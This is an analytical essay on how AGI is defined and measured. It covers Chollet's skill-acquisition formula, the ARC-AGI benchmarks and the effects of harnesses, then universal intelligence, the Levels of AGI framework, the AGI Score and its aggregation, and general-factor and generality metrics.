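Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making it any better at dealing with new situations. His extreme example is a program that stores every situation it has met along with the right action, then handles a new situation by looking up the nearest match. With unlimited recordings of a video game, it could reach any level of skill at that game and still be unable to play any other. A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000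 years of Dota 2 play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over some scope of tasks. The definition accounts for a system's priors (what it knows about a task before practising), its experience (the useful new information it gets from practice) and the task's generalisation difficulty (how far the test differs from the practice). The scope matters because Wolpert's theorem shows that no learner can be good at every conceivable problem. Chollet chooses the tasks that people can do, and he treats general intelligence as a matter of degree.

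### The formula

For each task, the score is roughly skill times generalisation difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. In full, the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ_C p_C × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is how much we value solving it. C is a curriculum (one possible course of training), and p_C is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that reaches θ half the time loses about half the credit.

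The other three terms are amounts of information. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has r to work from. Let S be the shortest solution to the task, L_0 the learner before training, L_t the learner at step t, and S_train the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Then:

- P = [H(S) − H(S | L_0)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the learner starts with.
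- E = Σ_t [H(S | L_t) − H(S | L_t, data_t)] / H(S). This adds up the useful information in each step's data that the learner didn't already have.
- GD = H(S | S_train, L_0) / H(S). This is the share of the solution that is still missing from the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples. (Chollet's wording at one point makes it the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

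Material that a learner fails to absorb the first time counts against the learner again the next time. Once the learner has absorbed it, repeats don't count, because they contain nothing new.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and three systems all reach the same skill, with θ and ω both equal to 1. The quick learner and the slow learner each start with 200 of those bits. The quick learner absorbs the other 800 the first time it sees them. The slow learner has to see the material repeatedly, so its exposure counts as 3,800 bits in total. For both, the simplest program that fits the training examples lacks 500 bits of the solution. The third system's programmers built in 900 bits, and only 50 are missing after the training examples are taken into account.

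| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Priors, P | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience, E | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Score, GD / (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

A benchmark of skill would rank all three equally. By Chollet's formula, the quick learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one on this task and ten times as intelligent as the pre-programmed system. The pre-programmed system scores badly because it had so little left to work out, even though its priors and experience add up to no more than the quick learner's.

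These numbers are invented, and nobody could obtain real ones. No program can compute H for every string, and the shortest solution to a real task is practically never known. The formula also assumes that the learner starts each task afresh. It scores how efficiently a system learns now, but doesn't test whether its learning improves, and Peter Voss's definition of AGI requires that improvement. Chollet says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning.

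Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a prior. Chollet subtracts knowledge about the world but not knowledge about how to learn, which he considers part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is subjective. It is especially hard to draw for a language model, which gets both kinds of knowledge from the same pretraining.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average) in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to pick out the object that appears most often. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid and gets credit only if every cell is right.

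The design controls each part of the formula without measuring it. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. To limit priors, the puzzles rely only on a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which some developmental psychologists call core knowledge and think people are born with. Each puzzle has its own rule, and some puzzles stay secret, so that neither a system nor its developers can prepare for them. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so two systems that both solve 80% get the same score, even if one has practised on a million similar puzzles.

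Chollet listed other weaknesses in 2019. He hadn't measured the puzzles' generalisation difficulty or shown that scores predicted anything outside the test. He also thought all-or-nothing marking was too crude. He suggested letting the test-taker ask for more examples and scoring how much feedback it needed.

Language models did very badly on the puzzles for years. The best score of OpenAI's GPT models rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this result a surprising advance in adapting to new tasks.

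ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules or steps in one puzzle. People take about 300 seconds on a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6%. By September 2026, GPT-6 had reached 95.0%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

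At least some of this progress may come from extensive training on similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third test, describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation suspects that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

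Vakde took the opposite approach in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, training a small Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on only the ARC puzzles. The model scored 44%. Vakde considers ARC-AGI-1 still unsolved as a test of data efficiency. That seems right, because under Chollet's formula 44% from about a thousand puzzles could easily rate higher than 98% from a model trained on an unknown number of them.

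### ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Without instructions, the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game's levels get harder and combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

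The score for a level compares the number of actions a system takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A system can earn a little extra for beating the baseline, but not enough to make up for a level it never completes. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A system that finishes the first four levels with twice the baseline number of actions and fails the last therefore scores 10/15 × 25%, or about 17%. The final score is the average over all games.

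To set the baseline, ARC Prize had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

ARC Prize's statement that humans score 100% therefore means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person would get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The baseline leaves out people who gave up, and squaring penalizes slow play heavily.

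This scoring is much closer to Chollet's formula, because each action gives the player a little experience, and it resembles the interactive test he suggested in 2019. But the score doesn't account for priors or for any experience before the game starts. Every action counts the same, whether or not it taught the player anything, and even someone who understood a game immediately would need some actions to win it. The test again controls generalisation difficulty but doesn't measure it. Each game is also scored separately, so the test doesn't show whether a system learns its fiftieth game faster than its first.

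### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the score of leading AI systems at 0.26%. The paper's April revision gives 0.50% for the best of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Scores stayed below 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports, and then rose quickly:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
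|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

The two tests evidently measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol was within three points of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-2 but 55 points behind it on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness. Some smaller models still show the same pattern. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

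Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The harness is the software around a model that decides what it sees and remembers. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

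| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning barely helped Astra when its memory was intact. In the Standard harness, it performed better with no private reasoning than with a little. With none, it may have written more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps, but this is only a guess.

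Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2's 100% came with the Provider Adapter.

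In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline counts only people who completed the level, so Astra was outperforming the typical successful player. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

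The replays show that Astra kept track of each game in its own shorthand, listing where objects were, how they interacted and which steps to take next. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Astra was building a model of each game from a few moves, which is a clear case of learning within a task.

### Why passing doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It reported that Astra had matched and surpassed people on its measure of action efficiency, but said it was "not claiming" the model was AGI, though others were.

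A system that could learn any human skill efficiently would be able to learn these games, so a system that can't learn them isn't AGI. But a system that can learn them may still not be AGI, because the definition covers every other human skill too. Similarly, someone who can read the largest letters on an eye chart may still have poor eyesight.

By its own account in September, ARC Prize warned at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". If so, it has not moved the goalposts, because it did not first say that passing meant AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper fits this account. It calls the gap between AI and people a moving target by definition, says that new versions will be necessary, and describes what it would take to beat the test without calling that AGI.

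Other statements by the foundation did encourage people to expect more. On its website, ARC Prize says we can declare that AGI has arrived when an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's contest, treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. Someone who read both could reasonably conclude that Astra's result marked the arrival of AGI. The formal definition rules this out with the word "any", which is missing from the website's sentence.

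On balance, ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI follows from the kind of test this is and doesn't break a promise. The bigger problem is that a series of one-way tests can never show that a system is AGI. Presumably the series would end when nobody could devise another test that people pass and machines fail, but that depends on how hard the designers try and what they choose to test.

ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) and open-ended innovation. Untrained members of the public could solve ARC-AGI-3, but few of them could improve an AI system. If the next test requires abilities that only some experts have, it will hold AI to a higher standard than the earlier tests did. That standard could be defensible, since experts are human too, but ARC Prize should announce the change before the results come in.

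### Does the score measure learning efficiency?

Under Chollet's 2019 rules, Astra's result is hard to read as a measurement of intelligence. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, and wrote that a system with more prior knowledge than a test assumes shouldn't take that test. Astra was trained on far more text than any person could read. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its training resembled ARC-AGI-3, or whether it was trained on imitations of the test's games in the months after the test came out.

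One reply is that the formula penalizes only relevant knowledge, and most of what Astra knows doesn't help in these games. The designers tried to avoid making games that resembled existing ones. They also checked whether any two games were too similar by testing whether one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs. The 55 games used to test commercial models are not public, though running them through a developer's servers carries a small risk of a leak. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the games, often including experience with video games.

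This reply is evidence against the idea that Astra had memorised the answers. But Astra could still have practised on thousands of similar games, and then much of what looks like learning would be recognition, as it was for the small Transformers that memorised their training tasks. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from targeting the test, but it can examine only the finished model. So the result is good evidence that Astra learns the rules of a new grid game in few moves, but weak evidence about how much experience it needed to gain that ability.

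The games are also a narrow class, as ARC Prize agrees, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. On Chollet's view, this limits what the score means, because intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks. He warned in 2019 that his hopes for ARC might fail as earlier hopes for chess had, when a machine that beat the world champion revealed little about intelligence in general.

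The foundation replies that its tests have a good record of detecting real advances. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low while language models grew, then jumped with the first reasoning models, which went on to change how people write software. This record is suggestive, but Chollet said a statistical study of what scores predict was needed, and this isn't one. In at least one case, a low score evidently didn't mean that a model was bad at hard new problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI says it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

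### What the harness changes

Part of that low score came from the official testing software. OpenAI found that it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long, so the model had to work out each game almost from the beginning on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

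Harnesses can raise scores much further than that. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan, all without changing the models' weights. The 99% warrants some caution because the researchers used a stronger model to rerun games that had gone badly and kept the better score. They also used the public games, which ARC Prize considers too easy and too well known to count.

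Success with a special harness may not carry over even to other ARC games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The foundation takes the 97.1% score as evidence that models can perceive the games well enough, although the models receive each picture as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning on this test.

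Chollet's rule for which harnesses to allow is reasonable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he excludes harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that developers report them along with the cost. OpenAI's memory settings qualify. They also make the comparison with people fairer, since the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, and it now publishes both scores. For a learning-based definition, the 99.9% seems the better measure of what Astra can learn, though it reflects the model and its memory system together.

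### Efficient in what?

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only by the number of actions a system takes. A system can think for hours, or simulate a game thousands of times, before it makes a move, without penalty. The paper describes actions as a stand-in for data, time, computing and risk, and calls this choice "opinionated". Within a game, actions are a fair measure of data and risk, since each one reveals something and may lead to a loss, but they are a poor measure of computing because a system can take fewer actions by thinking more.

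The ranking can change completely if efficiency is measured in another unit. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so having all ten try a game cost less than half as much as one attempt by Astra. The gap is probably wider when measured in energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, though the price OpenAI charges for Astra doesn't measure the energy it uses.

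A defender of the test can answer that Chollet's formula doesn't count computing either. He listed computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added, but thought information efficiency was the most useful for research. To measure how much a system learns from a given experience, counting actions makes more sense than counting dollars, which also depend on hardware and pricing. But a definition that requires learning "as efficiently as a human" is incomplete if it doesn't name the unit. Astra meets that standard if the unit is actions but not if it is dollars.

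The annual ARC Prize contest shows another trade-off, between computing and developers' work. Contestants must run their systems offline on limited hardware, and according to Faisal, the 2026 winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. It used an open model that kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. The entry needed very little computing, but Frieder attributes its performance to many design and training choices made for these tests. In Chollet's terms, some of the intelligence in that score is the developer's, and neither the number of actions nor the amount of computing measures that contribution.

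## What do the other definitions of AGI measure?

ARC-AGI-3 at least counts the moves a system needs to work out a game. The other main definitions of AGI measure what a system can do in the end. Under them, learning matters only as far as it improves the result, and how much it does varies a good deal from one definition to another.

| Definition | What counts | How to test it | Place of learning |
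|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (2007) | Reward earned across all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | Only by approximation | Never named, but no agent can score well without it |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Rank among skilled adults on most mental tasks | No agreed set of tasks | A requirement for being general |
| AGI Score (2025) | Ten mental abilities, compared with a well-educated adult's | Adapted human tests, marked by hand | About a tenth of the marks |
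| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Doing most paid work better than people | No agreed test | None |

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their definition, success at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it measures how complicated the environment is.

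The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Equal weights would make the sum infinite, because there are infinitely many environments. Weighting by simplicity also favours agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Suppose a light has flashed red, green, red, green. It may keep alternating, or alternate until the thousandth flash and then stay red. The second pattern takes a longer program to describe, so an agent that bets on the first does better overall.

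Nobody can calculate the score exactly because, as with Chollet's formula, no program can find the shortest program in every case. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and K depends on the programming language. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the score by testing agents in a sample of randomly generated environments. This method can compare simple learning programs, but the random environments rarely resemble anything a person would want a machine to do.

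The formula rewards learning, though it doesn't mention it. For example, two equally simple environments might each have two levers and allow 100 pulls. In one, only the left lever gives a reward, and in the other, only the right. An agent that always pulls left scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5. An agent that tries the left lever once and switches if it gets no reward scores 1 and 0.99, an average of 0.995. A slower learner would score somewhere in between. Legg and Hutter, unlike Chollet, deduct nothing for what an agent knew beforehand, but no builder could supply the answers for infinitely many environments.

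Two results from DeepMind connect this to meta-learning. In 2019 Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed networks with memory that train on sequences from many different sources. They showed that the best predictions such a network can make are those of an ideal Bayesian, who weights each possible source by how well it fits the sequence so far. A network that makes these predictions has learned to learn in the same sense as RL².

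In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues pushed this towards its limit by running random programs on a simulated general-purpose computer and training networks to predict the output. If coin flips choose the bits of a program, the chance of getting any particular n-bit program is 1/2^n. Short programs are therefore more likely, so simple patterns turn up more often, much as in Legg and Hutter's weighting. The ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction, which can learn any computable pattern, though no computer can run it exactly. The trained networks approximated it well enough to predict some kinds of sequence that they hadn't trained on.

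So if the training tasks are varied enough, meta-learning and universal intelligence lead to much the same kind of system. The argument has two gaps. These networks only predicted, whereas Legg and Hutter's agents also have to act. And they match the ideal predictor only if they are large enough and have unlimited data.

### Levels of AGI

Legg also helped develop a much more practical definition. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single threshold for AGI with a grid that classifies systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do that well).

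| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

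Percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is ranked against that of fluent, literate adults. A system's general level is the one it reaches on most mental tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other tasks at the Emerging level, which made it an "Emerging AGI". Physical skills add to a system's generality, but Morris and colleagues don't require them.

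Morris and colleagues argue that a general system must be able to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare it in advance for every possible use. One of the nine definitions they reviewed, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, makes learning central. It describes AGI as AI that isn't specialised but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the closest match to this definition.

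Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark. They leave open which tasks one should include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning, should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. If learning isn't compulsory and is only one task among hundreds, a system could fail it and still perform well on "most" tasks.

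Google DeepMind took a step towards a test in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides thinking into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Learning has six varieties, including learning by watching, by practice and from reward. It also covers taking in new facts, so a system that takes in a fact but loses it a week later has a memory problem rather than a learning problem. Burnell and colleagues add that truly robust systems should both learn new skills and retain them.

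Their protocol has three steps:

1. Test the system on many held-out tasks for each faculty, and have an independent party check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty.

In 2023 the comparison group was adults with the relevant skill, but now it is people who finished school. This makes the standard looser in one way, since a system could know more law than most of these people and still know less than a mediocre lawyer. The new standard is also stricter in another way, because it doesn't average across faculties. Burnell and colleagues consider a system to have a significant weakness if it falls below the human median on even one faculty.

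They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This understates the system's performance, because few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, one in eleven would be.

The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Several faculties, including learning, still lack good tests, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) launched a public contest to build the evaluations the framework needs.

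### The AGI Score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored real AI systems in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. The theory places general intelligence at the top, a number of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. One standard version, described in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities and test ten others, each worth a tenth of the total score.

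| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
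| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Lasting learning is scored under long-term memory storage, where both models got zero. The reasoning section also has one mark for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and neither model earned it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% without being able to retain anything new, which they describe as a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores instead of relying on the total.

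Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used figures from the 2025 table. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd says he expects GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory.

A new score for memory would also depend on who marked it. Models can now keep notes from one day to the next, so a system could summarise the ending of yesterday's story by looking it up. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably object. They use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover up a weakness, such as a huge prompt that stands in for long-term memory or a search engine that stands in for reliable recall. They think such workarounds are inefficient and fail when a job needs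 weeks of accumulated context, and they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights instead. But their task descriptions test only whether the system remembers, so two reasonable markers could give the same system 0 and 10 for memory storage. That difference is a third of the gap between the total scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Some gaps are also harder to close than others. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the necessary advances into routine engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and shifts on the scale of the Transformer. Each point counts equally toward the total score, whichever kind of advance it requires.

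### May strengths make up for gaps?

Adding up the marks lets a strength in one ability cancel a weakness in another. GPT-5's perfect marks in mathematics and writing make up for its lack of lasting memory. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, doesn't allow this:

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

Measured by the geometric mean, GPT-5 has made no progress toward AGI, because its memory score of 0 brings the whole mean to 0%. If that score rose to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed, the geometric mean would rise to 54%, while the ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 60%.

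Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these as two points on a scale. For ten abilities with scores s_i, the generalised mean is

M_p = ( (1/10) × Σ_i s_i^p )^(1/p)

When p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average of the ten scores. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As p approaches negative infinity, M_p approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

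His figure for GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, not 0. He started from a slightly older total of 58%, but the difference is mainly due to his replacing the zero with a tiny number, since any zero makes a geometric mean 0. The result depends heavily on that number. With the scores in the table, a floor of one millionth gives 15%, one billionth gives 8% and one hundredth gives 39%. These differences are meaningless because nobody has measured GPT-5's memory that precisely.

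Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where its Pro version scored about 18%. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things. GPT-6 has since reached 95% on ARC-AGI-2. If the two measures moved together, GPT-6 would have almost no weak abilities left, and nobody has published a profile that shows this.

His argument that abilities depend on one another is better. Reasoning needs working memory, learning needs somewhere to store what is learned, and a complex system often does no better than its worst part. But people often work around gaps in their abilities, so a strict rule that strengths can't offset weaknesses gives the wrong result for them. A deaf historian would score 0 for auditory processing, and so 0 overall by the geometric mean, despite clearly having general intelligence.

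It seems best to treat only some gaps as disqualifying, and a lack of lasting learning is the strongest candidate because lasting learning can close other gaps. A system that reads charts poorly but learns well may improve, while one that is superb at mathematics but retains nothing will have the same weaknesses next year unless its developers retrain it. Equal weights of 10% don't reflect this effect of learning on other abilities. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) raise a similar possibility in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, that a sufficiently advanced AGI might teach itself to overcome any relative weakness.

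### Do the scores share a general factor?

A total makes more sense if the separate scores reflect something in common, as they seem to in people. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single factor, g. To see how strong such a factor is, researchers find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, it typically captures 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

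Krakauer ran the same analysis on 19 language models and five benchmarks, and one factor captured 90% of the variation. In a larger study he discusses, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, one factor captured 66% of the variation across 591 models and 12 tests. On this evidence, language models have a stronger general factor than people do.

There are more mundane explanations for the correlations. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so test scores will correlate strongly in any set of models from several years. Most models also train on much the same internet text, and developers train towards well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac themselves concluded that the tests measure achievement, which is closer to what someone has picked up at school than to the ability to solve new problems, and a learning-based definition of AGI has to distinguish the two.

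Krakauer thinks the factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, it captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when specialised reasoning models appeared. The later group had only four models, which can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so the first factor would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer says his samples are too small for firm conclusions.

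He also suggests that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about these correlations. This can't be right as it stands, because a general factor describes how systems in a group differ, not what any of them can do. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for memory storage. If every model scored 0, the test would show no variation and would drop out of the analysis. The general factor could then look as strong as ever, even though no model could remember what happened yesterday.

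The same caution applies to single-number rankings. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that scores GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. The index is useful for tracking progress, but readers can't tell from either score whether a model lacks some ability entirely.

Scores on human tests also may not predict how machines behave. Much of the reason for measuring g in people is that it helps to predict how well they will do at school and at work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a study that ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires made for people, then by their behaviour on related tasks. The two rankings didn't match, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that decades of testing people show that a test is repeatable,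 but not that it measures the same property in a machine. Words such as "memory" may also change meaning. Chen points out that we can say a computer's memory is full, or add more, but can't do either with a person's.

This is a serious objection to reading 57% as "57% of the way to a human mind", but it weakens the individual results less. A system that can't recall a story from yesterday has a real limitation, whatever the test measures in people.

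### Separating generality from capability

José Hernández-Orallo studies how to measure intelligence in people, animals and machines. In 2021, he and his colleagues proposed a way to measure how general a single system is without comparing it to a group. They consider a system general if it can do all kinds of tasks up to some level of difficulty. An assistant that could do every easy task but no hard ones would count as fully general.

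Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system gets right. Then:

- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve ψ(h).
- H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system gets right.
- Spread, S, is √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)).
- Generality is 1/S.

Suppose two systems are tested on tasks whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The first system gets everything right up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it. Its capability is 5 and the tasks it gets right have an average difficulty of 2.5, so its spread is √(5 × (5 − 5)) = 0 and its generality is infinite. The second system gets half the tasks right at every difficulty, perhaps because it knows half the subjects perfectly and the other half not at all. Its capability is also 5, but the tasks it gets right have an average difficulty of 5, so its spread is √(5 × (10 − 5)) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. Both systems would score 50% on an ordinary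 benchmark with equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty.

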